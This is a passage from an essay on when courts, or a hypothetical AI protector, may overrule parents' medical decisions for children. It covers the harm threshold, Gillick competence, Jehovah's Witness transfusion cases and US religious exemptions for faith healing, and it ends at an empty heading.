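In 2009 a Minnesota judge ordered treatment for Daniel Hauser, a thirteen-year-old with Hodgkin lymphoma. His family objected and preferred alternative remedies, but chemotherapy cures most children with this disease. His case resembles Colin's in most respects. Each boy had a cancer that would probably kill him without treatment, neither could wait long, and neither family had an alternative known to work. The cases differ in net benefit, because harsh treatment gave Daniel a very good chance of a long life, whereas Colin would probably have died even with it. Daniel also objected to the treatment himself, and whether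 a boy of thirteen can refuse it is a separate question.

The ruling in Colin's case is open to doubt. Many people would accept a dreadful treatment for a 40 per cent chance of living when the alternative was certain death, and some would want the same for their child. According to Diekema, the judges also counted the parents' autonomy against the treatment, although his condition is supposed to measure the benefit to the child. He conceded that one could disagree with the judges' weighing. So two judges could apply all eight conditions carefully and still reach opposite verdicts in Colin's case.

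A better forecast would help with part of this problem. The 40 per cent figure described children like Colin, and an advanced AI might have predicted much more accurately how he would respond. But if it had confirmed his own chance as 40 per cent, someone would still have had to decide how much suffering that chance was worth.

### Whether harm is a clearer test

People often favour a harm threshold because harm seems easier to recognise than a child's best interests. Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need*, doubts this and points to four English cases. In each, a childless couple of African origin living in Britain went to a clinic in Africa after fertility treatment had failed. The women went through what they took to be labour and came home with babies who were not genetically theirs. They all sincerely believed that the babies were their own and gave them exemplary care.

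The judges disagreed about whether the babies faced harm. In one case, the judge thought the child would suffer from growing up believing his birth was a miracle, and might be devastated to learn the truth. The authorities removed him permanently. In another, the judge saw the couple as victims of an elaborate scam, and newspapers reported that the couple kept the baby. A third judge decided that the child had suffered harm but that the couple had not inflicted it, and that couple reportedly kept the child too.

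The last of these rulings depended on who had caused the harm, which English law requires judges to consider in care cases, so the disagreement was not entirely about what harm means. The cases still show that conscientious judges can disagree about whether children in very similar families are at risk.

Birchley also thinks that "harm" sounds like an accusation. English judges do not regard Jehovah's Witnesses as bad parents, and they avoid the word when they authorise blood transfusions for Witnesses' children. Saunders replies that parents will resent being overruled whatever word the judge uses, and that they may prefer a test under which they are overruled less often.

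Saunders argues that best interests cannot be the clearer test, because it requires considering possible benefits as well as possible harms, which only adds uncertainty. Archard and colleagues answer that "best" at least has a natural stopping point, while somebody has to decide where harm becomes "significant". They are right about easy comparisons. A judge can know that a repaired palate is better than an unrepaired one without deciding how bad the unrepaired one is. In a case like Colin's, neither test is clear, because both require the judge to weigh a chance of life against great suffering.

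Diekema admitted that "significant" and "serious" need interpretation, but he thought it was more important to ask the right question than to ask a precise one.

### Mill, religion and good enough parents

Diekema started from John Stuart Mill's claim in *On Liberty* that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Taylor (2023), in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, argues that Mill does not support limiting intervention to cases of serious harm. In her reading, Mill's principle only determines which actions are society's business, and what a parent does to a child always is. To decide whether society may step in, Mill asked whether someone had failed in a duty to another person. Parents owe their children much more than keeping them alive and free from disability, so Taylor thinks the state may in principle enforce much more than Diekema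 allows. Her example is laws against hitting a child even once, which is not a serious harm in Diekema's sense. Many places still allow it, so the example will not convince everyone.

Saunders had already partly defended Diekema, arguing that people can accept the same principle for different reasons and that Diekema's conditions owe more to Feinberg than to Mill. Taylor replies that Feinberg does not help either, because he held only that preventing harm is always a good reason for a law, which leaves room for other good reasons. She seems right about both philosophers, but a harm threshold can be justified without them. Diekema also argued, independently of Mill, that families need space and freedom from intrusion to flourish.

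Taylor accepts that the state need not enforce every duty parents have, and remarks that trying to supervise them all would be extremely inefficient. She had human officials in mind. An AI protector might supervise every parent at very little cost. Inefficiency would then no longer be a reason for restraint, and the case for it would have to rest on what constant enforcement does to a family.

Religion raises a different difficulty. Saunders, citing a 2019 paper by Brummett, notes that judgements of harm sometimes depend on metaphysical assumptions, or beliefs about what is ultimately real. If a transfusion really did deprive the six-year-old of eternal life, it would harm her far more than bleeding to death. Diekema raised this problem as an objection to the best interests test, but it also applies to his own. He found the case easy because he considered her death but not her salvation.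 Ignoring the parents' reasons does not make that choice neutral, because their belief is about what will happen to her.

A defender of the threshold can reply that the judge does not have to declare the parents' faith false. People of any religion can check what severe blood loss does to a child, but not what a transfusion does to her soul, and a government with citizens of many faiths has good reason to act on evidence they can all examine. This reply is reasonable, but it still gives the parents' belief no weight against the child's life. An AI protector that took the same position should admit this to the parents and not claim that it was only measuring harm.

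Saunders would drop harm as the test and ask whether parenting is good enough. He gives the example of parents who move to another town for work. Their daughter loses her friends and her school, and she may be significantly worse off than if they had stayed, but nobody should stop the move if she still has a good life. Parents might also leave a child no worse off than before and still fail to give her something they owe her. Defining harm as whatever justifies intervention doesn't help, because harm could then no longer explain why intervention is justified.

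The example of the move is a good one, and an AI protector that only compared a child's life before and after each decision would misjudge it. But Saunders does not say what counts as good enough, or whether the standard should be the same for rich and poor families. Until someone does, his test gives less guidance than Diekema's eight conditions.

### How much risk people would accept

Nair and colleagues tried to measure the threshold. They recruited 242 Americans online, paid them a dollar each, and used the answers of the 178 who finished the survey and passed an attention check. The participants imagined treating a premature baby with a serious breathing disorder. Without treatment, the baby had a 30 per cent risk of death, and the standard drug cut this to 15 per cent. The parents objected to the drug, which came from pigs. Half the participants read that the objection was religious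 and half that it was ethical.

The researchers then asked about substitutes less effective than the standard drug. Most respondents would allow one that raised the risk of death from 15 to 19 per cent, but support fell as the risk rose to 24 and then 29 per cent. When asked whether the parents could refuse all treatment, which doubled the baby's risk of death, 28 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. Slightly fewer, 26 per cent, would allow the substitute with a 29 per cent risk, although it was a little safer for the baby than no treatment. People may feel more responsible for giving a poor treatment than for withholding a good one, or they may have struggled with the percentages.

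Participants supported religious parents more than parents with ethical objections when a substitute raised the risk of death. But in a separate question about refusing a blood transfusion, they were less sympathetic to a religious refusal than to one based on other reasons. A protector that followed public opinion would treat one faith better than another, which Diekema wanted to prevent by ignoring parents' reasons.

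From these answers, Nair and colleagues suggested that parents might be free to accept up to a 5 per cent added risk of death or long-term disability, and higher risks of lesser harms. They offered this as a starting point for debate and acknowledged that 5 per cent may be too high. They put the risk of dying on the road at about one in 10,000 a year, a risk nearly everyone lets parents accept for their children. To prevent one death, doctors would have to overrule at most 20 families at a threshold of 5 per cent, but up to 10,000 families at a threshold of one in 10,000.

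The survey is weak evidence about what the threshold ought to be. It was small, its participants were more educated and more often female than Americans overall, and none was responsible for a real baby. Doctors may also be much stricter with parents. Nair and colleagues cite a survey of 957 American oncologists in which more than 80 per cent thought it unacceptable to let parents refuse chemotherapy for a child with a moderate to good prognosis.

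### Where the experts agree

In June 2022, 17 scholars of paediatric ethics, including Kopelman, Diekema and Ross, met for three days at Saint Louis University. They agreed on six recommendations, which Salter, Hester and colleagues published in *Pediatric decision making* (2023). Rotermund, in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions*, gives the full wording. In summary:

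- Parents have wide but not unlimited discretion over their child's health care.
- Parents should protect and promote the child's health while balancing it against practical limits and their other obligations.
- Clinicians should put the child's health first and base their advice on professional judgement and the best evidence.
- Clinicians and parents should tell children what is going on and ask what they think, as far as their development allows.
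- Clinicians should seek state intervention when milder measures have failed and the parents' decision either creates a significant risk that the child will soon suffer serious harm or leaves her basic interests unmet.
- Clinicians and parents should try to decide together.

The recommendation on state intervention joins Diekema's test and Ross's with "or", which makes it broader than Diekema's alone. A child whose parents neglect her basic interests could qualify for help before any serious harm was imminent. The group wrote for children from infancy to primary school and said newborns, teenagers and wards of the state needed further study. Their agreement therefore covers the girl who needs blood but not the thirteen-year-old who wants to go to his initiation.

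Building on this agreement, Diekema and his co-authors argue in *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* (2024) that much of the conflict between the tests is superficial, because the tests sometimes lead to the same answer and often address different problems. This fits the views of Kopelman and Diekema, who both look for serious harm before the state steps in. It fits the Gard case less well, since the parents and the hospital disagreed about when a court may intervene, and the Court of Appeal had to reject one of their positions.

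The different roles are clearest in a teaching case from Salter's (2026) *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*. Jaylen is nine and has Crohn's disease, a bowel condition that keeps him from playing football with his friends. His doctor recommends the drug infliximab. His parents worry about what it may do to his immune system over many years, and want to try an elimination diet that no published evidence supports. The doctor fears that Jaylen will get worse and stop growing properly, but Jaylen is in no immediate danger.

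Salter leaves the case open for discussion. Under Diekema's conditions, the doctor should keep recommending the drug but not yet ask the state to impose it, because the harm is not imminent. The doctor could agree to a short trial of the diet, with regular checks on Jaylen's growth and a set date for reconsidering the decision. An AI protector could likewise tell parents what it thinks is best for their child every time they ask, and use force only when the harm threshold is met.

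Kingsley and Derrington, who advise hospitals on ethics, report that clinicians sometimes threaten parents with state intervention in cases that fall well short of the accepted tests for overruling them. These clinicians often do not know why the parents decided as they did, feel powerless to help the child, and see calling child protective services as their only option. In many of these disputes, the parents' choice is ethically permissible. Kingsley and Derrington describe their own experience and do not say how often this happens.

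A doctor has the state behind her even when she makes no threats, and *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity* describes the state's authority as "never fully absent" from the consulting room. The paper also argues that only courts, child protection agencies or other public bodies can legitimately interfere with a parent's choice. An AI protector would hold that power itself, so parents might take all its recommendations as orders. Jaylen's parents could give up the diet out of fear, even though the harm threshold would let them try it. To leave them a real choice, the AI would have to tell them whether it would stop them each time it advised against something.

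## The child's own future and voice

The best interests standard and the harm threshold both judge a parent's decision by its effect on the child's welfare. Some philosophers start instead with the adult she will become. At eighteen she will have the right to choose her own religion, work and spouse, and her parents can take some of those choices away long before then. She is also a person already, and by fifteen she may have firm views about her own life, even if they match her parents' exactly.

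### Rights held in trust

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg named the child's "right to an open future" in a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future". *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) explains that Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them. Adults and children both have some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Children have a special claim to food, shelter and protection because they depend on adults. Other rights, such as religious freedom, belong to people who can make their own choices. Feinberg thought that children have these adult rights "in trust", so everyone else must save those rights for the child until the child grows up.

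The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the example of a two-month-old baby. The baby cannot walk yet, so nobody can stop him from walking down the street today, but someone who cut off his legs would violate his right to walk there as an adult. The bioethicist Dena Davis makes the same point about sterilising a child.

Feinberg's idea explains how parents can wrong a child who feels no loss at the time. A girl whose parents never let her learn to read may be happy at seven, but at twenty most jobs will be closed to her. Like dignity of risk, the idea supports the parents who let their eight-year-old walk home. It counts against the initiation rite, because the boy cannot undo a circumcision. In *The child's right to an open future*, Darby (2013) asks whether Feinberg's principle applies to circumcision without a medical reason.

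### How open a future can be

Feinberg sometimes asked for much more, writing that education should send a child into the adult world "with as many open opportunities as possible". No upbringing can keep every option open, because some options exclude others. It is hard to become a surgeon after an Amish childhood, or an Amish farmer after a childhood in Chicago.

Millum gives two examples of parents who close off options without doing anything wrong. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, although the sect offering it admits only people baptised as infants. Shamina, like the parents in Saunders's example, moves for work, and her son's new school offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. Parents would go bankrupt if they also had to supply every opportunity that adult rights protect, since freedom of political speech alone covers publishing a newspaper and broadcasting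 on television.

Trying to maximise a child's options can also harm the child. Feinberg thought parents should respect a child's natural inclinations as far as they can, but Millum points out that a lazy child still benefits from exercise and a shy child from practice with other people. Parents who refused to teach their daughter right from wrong, so that she could form her own character, would be neglecting her. A child who tries ten hobbies and drops them all may reach eighteen with many options but without doing anything well.

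Millum doubts that Feinberg proved the right to an open future exists. Feinberg's example of amputating a baby's legs is persuasive partly because amputation violates a right the baby has now, and it would be wrong even if he were never going to walk. Millum adds that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and a small child has not decided anything.

This last argument is less convincing, because an act today can violate a right that somebody will hold later. Someone who hides a bomb in a school, timed to explode in thirty years, wrongs children who have not been born yet. But this does not show that parents must give a child as many options as possible. Religious freedom means that nobody may stop Graeme's daughter from looking for a church when she grows up, but it did not require her father to make her eligible to join every local sect.

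Most philosophers who use Feinberg's phrase mean, more modestly, that parents must leave a child able to reason for herself, with a reasonable range of lives to choose from. Millum finds this plausible, but he says Feinberg gives no method for deciding which options belong in the range. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he also argues that the child's interests and other, less disputed rights make a separate right to an open future unnecessary.

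He is right that the phrase alone cannot settle a hard case. Deciding whether eight years of school are enough for an Amish child requires finding out what she would need to live elsewhere. The modest version is still useful to an AI protector because, like Ross's test of basic needs, it covers a child who never learns to read. Diekema's conditions could miss that child.

### Gillick and the mature minor

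Feinberg was mainly concerned with children who cannot yet choose for themselves, but some teenagers can. English law on this point comes from a 1980s dispute over government guidance that allowed doctors, in some circumstances, to give girls under sixteen contraceptive advice or treatment without their parents' consent. Mrs Gillick, a mother of five daughters, challenged the guidance and lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court. Lord Scarman wrote that the parents' right to decide about treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what is proposed.

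Doctors and judges call a child Gillick competent if she understands a treatment well enough to consent to it. Goold (2021) explains in *Children and Consent to Medical Treatment* that competence depends on the decision, so the same girl might be able to consent to a filling but not to heart surgery. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds can consent to treatment under a 1969 statute.

In the early 1990s, the Court of Appeal ruled that Scarman's words do not let a competent child refuse treatment as well as consent to it, though they seem to. The cases involved a fifteen-year-old who refused antipsychotic drugs and a sixteen-year-old with anorexia. A court may authorise treatment for anyone under eighteen, however competent. A girl of nearly sixteen, a Jehovah's Witness who had sickle cell disease, later asked the High Court to change this rule. The judge replied that only Parliament could do so,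 according to Mental Health Law Online's *Re X (A Child) (No 2)* (2021).

Critics ask how a girl can be competent to consent to treatment but not to refuse it. One answer, which Goold takes from the legal scholars Emma Cave and Craig Purshouse, is that the law protects the child's welfare rather than her autonomy. When a girl agrees to treatment, her doctor also thinks it will help her, whereas a refusal usually goes against her doctor's advice. This explains the rule, but it also means that competence does not decide the most serious cases. The legal scholar Jane Fortin thinks judges should say openly that society protects minors from their own dangerous mistakes, whether or not they are competent.

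American law presumes that minors cannot make medical decisions. Some states make an exception for mature minors, those whom a court judges able to make a particular decision. This exception can cover refusing treatment. The Connecticut Supreme Court's *In re Cassandra C.* (2015) reviews several versions. Illinois requires clear and convincing evidence that the minor can appreciate the consequences and exercise an adult's judgement. Maine's highest court asked whether the minor could weigh risks and benefits as well as an average person.

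### A boy in England and a girl in Connecticut

In September 1990, in a case known as Re E, an English hospital asked Mr Justice Ward for permission to give blood to A, a boy with leukaemia. A was two months short of sixteen, and he and his parents were Jehovah's Witnesses. The usual drugs offered an 80 to 90 per cent chance of full remission but would make transfusions necessary, so his doctors had tried an alternative that offered 60 per cent. After two weeks, his chances had fallen to 40 or 50 per cent, and he was in danger of a stroke or heart attack.

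Ward visited A in hospital and found him intelligent and calm. A said he would refuse blood even though he knew he might die. Ward nevertheless ruled that A was not competent and authorised the transfusions. Ward reasoned that A did not grasp how frightening it would be to fight for breath or how much it would hurt to watch his family suffer. A's doctor had thought it unnecessary to describe this to him, and Ward chose not to either. Ward also doubted that the boy's "will is fully free", given the strength of the faith around him, and thought his convictions might weaken with age.

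Doctors gave A blood against his wishes until he was an adult. He then refused any more and later died. Goold thinks we should therefore hesitate to override a teenager, since A knew his own mind at fifteen. That is a fair point about A, but we can't tell from his case how many other teenagers would have changed their minds. Ward also arguably preserved A's right to refuse until he was old enough to use it, though this meant giving A more than two years of treatment that he believed was wrong.

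Ward's finding that A was incompetent is harder to defend. Goold quotes the legal scholar Emily Jackson, who says that most adults do not fully understand what dying is like either. English law has allowed a woman to refuse kidney dialysis to avoid becoming old, ugly and poor. And A was ignorant partly because the adults had decided not to tell him. In a later case, a judge found a fourteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness incompetent because she did not know how she would die, although adults had deliberately kept this from her. An AI protector could make almost any child incompetent by withholding information, so it should try to inform a child before it treats her ignorance as grounds for finding her incompetent.

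Cassandra C. turned seventeen in the month she learned that she had Hodgkin lymphoma, the usually curable cancer that Daniel Hauser also had. She and her mother missed appointments, and her mother disputed the diagnosis, saying she wanted a "second opinion, not a second agreement". Connecticut's child protection agency took custody of Cassandra. At a hearing in November 2014, she promised to "start chemo tomorrow" if the judge let her go home, and he agreed. She had two treatments and then ran away. When she came back, she told her oncologist that she had never intended to start treatment and had made the promise only to get home.

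In December, Judge Quinn authorised the agency to make all of Cassandra's medical decisions. She had noticed that Cassandra "hung on her every word" when her mother testified, and found that the mother's opinions overshadowed Cassandra's. The state Supreme Court upheld the order in January. Officials said they wanted Cassandra to become a "healthy and happy adult", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Connecticut teen fighting state justices' ruling on forced chemotherapy* (2015).

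The justices thought Cassandra would fail any test of maturity, so they did not decide whether Connecticut recognises mature minors. She had to prove her maturity, and her side had offered no evidence of it. Her lawyers complained that the judge had treated her refusal itself as proof of incompetence. They had a point, since the oncologist testified that he would question the competence of an adult who made the same choice. Her lying to the judge and running away are also ambiguous evidence, because a determined adult might do both. The best evidence against her maturity was that she did not feel ill and said she might reconsider when she did, although doctors had told her repeatedly that waiting could be very dangerous.

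Cassandra was older than A, but the case for overruling her was stronger. A refused treatment consistently, for a settled reason, and accepted that he might die. Cassandra changed her account of what she wanted, and her plan to wait for symptoms was a medical mistake that could have killed her.

### When a belief is the child's own

Both judges worried about the parents' influence, but influence alone cannot disqualify a belief. Most people learn their first religion and many of their values from their parents, so the same test would disqualify many convictions that adults hold.

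Millum looks at how parents influence their children. You may persuade a man to stop drinking whisky by showing him evidence that heavy drinking causes cancer, but you may not hypnotise him into stopping without his consent. Parents may likewise pass on their values, but they wrong a child if they brainwash her so thoroughly that she can't think for herself.

In *Re J*, an English case, Cobb (2024) considered whether a boy raised as a Jehovah's Witness could refuse a blood transfusion if he bled badly during a kidney operation. J was an apprentice electrician aged seventeen years and seven months. He explained his beliefs in the witness box, had listened closely to the surgeons, and accepted a machine that would collect and return his own blood. He had also supported a dying school friend. Cobb found J's views "authentically his own" and let his refusal stand, and the operation went well.

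Cobb called the decision extremely finely balanced, but the danger was far smaller than in A's case. The surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and could not remember giving anyone a transfusion. So the ruling does not show that an English court would let a seventeen-year-old refuse blood when he would almost certainly die without it.

Goold suggests that judges use a list from the philosopher John Harris, who thinks a choice may not be fully autonomous if the person lacks self-control, reasons badly, has wrong information or holds unstable values. For a child, it would make sense to also ask whether she could disagree without losing her family and friends. The thirteen-year-old who wants to be initiated might not be able to, since he expects his friends to look down on him if he stays home. An AI protector could speak to him alone, tell him that boys have died, and ask whether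 he would still go if his friends accepted him either way. If he said yes, that would count in favour of letting him go, but he is much younger than J and the danger is much greater.

An AI that had known J since he was a baby might have had better evidence than a judge who heard him for one day, but it might also have influenced what he believed.

### A free ticket out

A protector could promise every child a way out instead of judging each child's beliefs. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a wizard who helps groups of like-minded people settle their own islands, where they can live by almost any rules they like. Conservative Christians start one community and lesbian separatists start another. A central government, UniGov, stops the communities from invading or polluting each other and mostly leaves adults alone. Alexander was writing about political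 philosophy, but UniGov is very similar to an AI protector.

Children are a problem for UniGov because they don't choose their island. Alexander asks what should happen if the Christians have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. At the very least, he says, UniGov must give her a free ticket out as soon as she asks and destroy any community that tries to stop her. He realises that this is not enough, because an abused child may be too young to know that she can leave, or may believe that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces "pretty strict laws on child-rearing". It also makes every child take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to leave.

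The class is a good idea, but it conflicts with another of Alexander's rules, which lets each community decide how much outside information to admit. He wants the class to teach a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and the Christians and the atheists would disagree about what that is. He also doesn't say what the laws on child-rearing contain, so we can't tell from his essay when UniGov may overrule a parent.

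Alexander's daughter can leave at any age. Suppose an AI protector promised less, letting parents decide everything until the child is eighteen, when she may leave with a ticket, some money and a place to live. That promise would be a good reason to tolerate strict dress, long prayers and a house without television, because she could give these up when she left.

But the promise is useless to a six-year-old who dies for lack of a blood transfusion. It is of little use to a woman who reaches eighteen unable to read or to speak the language spoken outside her community, an extreme form of the danger Douglas saw for Amish children. It also does nothing about suffering in the meantime, such as that of a boy whose father beats him every week for ten years before he leaves at eighteen.

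Alexander himself doubts that many people would use exit rights. Few Americans move to another country because they prefer its policies, since their friends, families, jobs and property keep them at home. For an eighteen-year-old, leaving might mean that her parents never speak to her again, and an AI protector could not fix that with money. So we can't conclude that she is content just because she stays.

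A guarantee that children can leave at eighteen can justify not interfering with parents over many things, but only if the child reaches that age alive, able to think for herself, educated enough to live somewhere else and aware that she can go. An AI protector would sometimes have to overrule parents during childhood to ensure this.

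## Refused medicine: what religious exemptions did

Children whose parents refuse medicine for religious reasons may not live to eighteen. Jehovah's Witnesses accept most medical care for their children but refuse blood transfusions. The Followers of Christ, a small church with congregations in Idaho and Oregon, rely on prayer and avoid doctors altogether. American judges have overruled Witness parents for decades, but many states have religious exemptions, which excuse parents who rely on prayer from the legal duty to provide medical care.

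### Blood transfusions

In Washington state in the 1960s, a judge could make a child a ward of the court when the parents refused a blood transfusion, and let the doctor give one if it became necessary. The state's 8,900 Jehovah's Witnesses sued judges, doctors and hospitals over ten such cases. They argued that parents who disagree with a doctor in good faith are not neglecting their children.

Three federal judges ruled against the Witnesses in 1967 in *Jehovah's Witnesses in State of Wash. v. King County Hosp*. Judge Lindberg wrote that the panel had to follow *Prince*. The Witnesses pointed out that Rutledge had limited *Prince* to its own facts, but Lindberg thought the state could still rely on it to protect a child's health. In *Jehovah's Witnesses in the State of Washington v. King County Hospital* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in one sentence that cited *Prince*,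 though Justices Douglas and Harlan wanted to hear argument first. Rutledge's passing remark about "ill health or death," which had not affected the outcome of Betty Simmons's case, now settled the law on transfusions.

These orders took custody from the parents only so that someone could authorise a blood transfusion. Jehovah's Witness parents object to this one treatment and otherwise look after their children as well as other parents do. Once the child is out of danger, keeping her from her parents would hurt her without protecting her.

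Courts keep control longer when treatment takes longer. In 2019, Florida officials took three-year-old Noah McAdams from his parents, who had stopped his chemotherapy for leukaemia after two rounds, partly because they feared the side effects. A court ordered more chemotherapy and placed him with his grandparents for several months (Drabiak, 2021, *Resolving Physician–Parent Disputes Involving Pediatric Patients*). An AI protector could likewise take over one decision for as long as the treatment lasts and leave everything else to the parents. The six-year-old hurt in the road accident would get her transfusion and then go home.

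### How the exemptions spread

Idaho did not always excuse parents who chose prayer. Its 1887 statutes made it a crime to withhold medical care from a child without a lawful excuse and did not mention religion as an excuse. In 1966, a judge took custody of a ten-year-old boy from a Followers family in which the mother and a four-year-old girl had recently died. The boy had pneumonia after measles and survived in hospital. The judge told the father, "The law governs conduct. Religion governs opinion," and said he could have the boy back if he agreed to provide medical care.

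Five years later, Idaho legislators rewrote the criminal code and barred the state from charging a parent with endangerment for treating a child by prayer alone. ProPublica's *Idaho law protects faith-healing parents. It wasn’t always that way* reports that legislative records do not clearly show where the wording came from. Congress then passed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act of 1974, which gave states grants to investigate child abuse. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare decided that only states with a religious exemption could receive the grants, and most states complied. In 1976, Idaho extended its exemption to child protection, which barred officials from placing a child in foster care solely because she lacked medical care.

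The federal government dropped the condition in 1983. The new rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Child Abuse and Neglect Prevention and Treatment* (2013), let states decide whether to treat a religious refusal as neglect. But a state that exempted such refusals still had to be able to get medical care to a child who needed it. Congress made a similar compromise in 1996. Under a section of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, federal law does not require parents to provide treatment against their religion, but states must be able to go to court to get treatment for a child who faces serious harm.

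Most states kept their exemptions anyway. *Medical Neglect*, a page by the advocacy group Secular Coalition for America, counts 34 states, plus the District of Columbia, that still give caregivers a religious defence. Not all of these states are conservative. InvestigateWest's *One thing the pandemic hasn’t changed* reports that Washington, where the Witnesses lost their case, also has an exemption.

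Some religious exemptions keep prosecutors from charging parents after a child has died, while others keep child protection workers from stepping in beforehand. Only the second kind legally prevents anyone from overruling a parent, but an exemption from prosecution can have the same effect if teachers and social workers take it to mean that parents have a right to refuse treatment.

### The children who died

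*Child Fatalities From Religion-Motivated Medical Neglect* (Asser and Swan, 1998) provides the fullest count of the deaths. Seth Asser is a paediatrician. Rita Swan, a former Christian Scientist whose son died, ran Children's Healthcare Is a Legal Duty (CHILD), a group that campaigned against the exemptions.

They started with CHILD's files, which came from newspapers, trial records, public documents and personal contacts, and then searched police and coroners' records for more detail. Of the 201 deaths they reviewed, they dropped 14 because the cause was uncertain and 15 because they could not establish that reliance on faith healing had played a part. That left 172 children who died between 1975 and 1995. They excluded children whose parents were Jehovah's Witnesses and had refused only blood.

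Asser and Swan then estimated each child's chance of survival with the ordinary medical care of the time. The chance was above 90 per cent for 140 of the children, so care would probably have saved at least 126 of them. It was above 50 per cent for another 18. Twelve children died of diabetes and seven of a ruptured appendix. A two-year-old choked on a bite of banana, and her parents called members of their church to pray for nearly an hour while she still showed some signs of life.

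These figures do not measure how dangerous it is to grow up in such a church, because Asser and Swan did not know how many children belonged to each one and so could not calculate a death rate. CHILD was also more likely to hear of a death that reached a newspaper or a courtroom than of a child who recovered or a death that a coroner recorded as natural. Ten of the 172 deaths were stillbirths, and it is harder to be sure that a doctor would have prevented those. The main finding is still convincing, because American children who get to a hospital rarely die of appendicitis.

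It is harder to show that exemptions caused the deaths. The study begins just after the federal condition took effect, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Asser and Swan rely instead on what they saw in the records. Some teachers thought they were powerless, so they ignored obvious symptoms and sent lessons home to bedridden children. One teenager asked her teachers for help because her family would not get treatment for her fainting spells. She ran away, the police returned her to her father, and three days later she died of a ruptured appendix. An AI protector should let children ask it for help directly and should look into every request.

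### Whether parents knew the law

Exemptions also left parents unsure what the law allowed. In 1984, four-year-old Shauntay Walker lay ill in Sacramento for 17 days while her mother, Laurie, relied on prayer and a Christian Science nurse. Shauntay died of meningitis without medical treatment, and prosecutors charged Laurie with involuntary manslaughter and felony child endangerment. In *Walker v. Superior Court* (1988), Laurie argued that a California law recognising healing by prayer protected her, and that if it did not, the state had failed to give her fair notice.

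Writing for the California Supreme Court, Justice Stanley Mosk rejected both arguments. The exemption belonged to a law requiring parents to support their children, and he held that it did not extend to manslaughter. Parents therefore had to judge for themselves when prayer became criminal negligence. The California Court of Appeal relied on this ruling in *People v. Rippberger* (1991) when it upheld the convictions of a couple whose eight-month-old daughter had died of the same disease.

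Massachusetts's highest court took a different view of fair notice in the case of David and Ginger Twitchell, Christian Scientists whose two-year-old son, Robyn, died of a bowel obstruction in 1986. In 1993, the court held that an exemption in one law did not excuse manslaughter, but it overturned the couple's convictions because the jury had not heard about an attorney general's opinion that might have led the parents to believe the law protected them.

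An unclear exemption is unfair to parents, who may learn what it means only when prosecutors charge them over their child's death. Swan later said that when she was a Christian Scientist, she had relied on her church to tell her the law. According to Asser and Swan, the church told members in Britain and Canada to obey laws requiring medical care for sick children, but told American members that the law let them withhold it. This suggests that a clear rule would have changed what some parents did. An AI protector could tell parents, well before a child fell ill, which conditions it would treat against their wishes.

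### Oregon and Idaho

The closest thing to a test of repeal comes from Oregon and Idaho, which both have Followers of Christ congregations. Oregon's medical examiner, Larry Lewman, told the Oregon House Judiciary Committee in March 1999 that three Followers children had died in Oregon City within seven months. He counted 18 deaths in the group over ten years and thought medical care could have prevented most or all of them. Later that year, as Steve Mayes of *The Oregonian* reported, legislators removed the spiritual healing defence for second-degree manslaughter and criminal mistreatment. They removed the remaining spiritual healing defences in 2011. Christian Scientists had testified against repeal in 1999, but their church supported the 2011 law.

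Idaho's exemption is still in force in 2026, and legislators have rejected repeated attempts to narrow it since 2014. For *Idaho children in a faith-healing sect keep dying* (Dutton, 2026), more than a dozen paediatricians and birth specialists reviewed the records of children from the sect who had died. They concluded that medical care could have saved at least 15 who died between 2015 and 2025. They could not assess six other deaths because the records were missing or incomplete, and they were unsure about four more.

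One of the 15 was Malachi, who died of pneumonia in October 2023, at two days old. Thirteen months later, his newborn brother Liam died of the same treatable condition while members of the church prayed over him. Sheriff's deputies came to the house both times, confirmed that the parents had committed no crime under Idaho law, and left. The danger to Liam was foreseeable, and a doctor's visit on the day of his birth might have saved him.

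Maicy, another of the 15, died at sixteen. She weighed 62 pounds and was just under four feet tall, because a benign tumour had disrupted her hormones for years. She was in no immediate danger on most days of her childhood, so an AI protector that read Diekema's imminence condition literally would have failed to protect her.

Oregon officials told Dutton that more parents sought medical care for their children after the law changed. *Laws protect faith healers in Idaho despite children’s deaths* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that Dutton also told the radio host Dave Miller about a "marked decline" in deaths in Oregon, "at least from what people know". Neither source gives figures.

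Deaths in Oregon have continued. Clackamas County's *Parents who failed to provide adequate care for child who died* (2025) lists six prosecutions of Followers parents since 2008, five of them over children who died. Three of those children died in 2008 and 2009, after the first repeal but before the second. The others died in 2017 and 2023. This count is lower than Lewman's 18 deaths in ten years, but it covers only prosecutions in one county, while he counted every death he knew of in the group. A fair comparison with Idaho would also require the number of children in the church in each state. The people who investigate these deaths saw parents change their behaviour, so repeal probably saved some children in Oregon, but nobody can say how many.

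The 2017 case shows more directly what intervention can do. Sarah Mitchell gave birth to premature twin girls at home, and one died after struggling to breathe for more than four hours. When a deputy medical examiner learned that the other twin was alive, he told the parents to get her to a doctor at once. The parents took her only after police said officers would do it otherwise, and she spent 11 days in hospital.

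Clackamas County also prosecuted the parents of Neil Beagley, a teenager who died of a urinary blockage in 2008. They said they had followed his wishes by treating him only with prayer, but a jury convicted them of criminally negligent homicide. At the 1999 hearing, the committee's lawyer had said that fifteen-year-olds in Oregon may refuse medical treatment. Neil's wishes deserved consideration, but he had grown up among people who regarded seeing a doctor as a sin. An AI protector would have needed to speak to him alone, early in his illness, before giving his wishes much weight.

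### The case for exemptions

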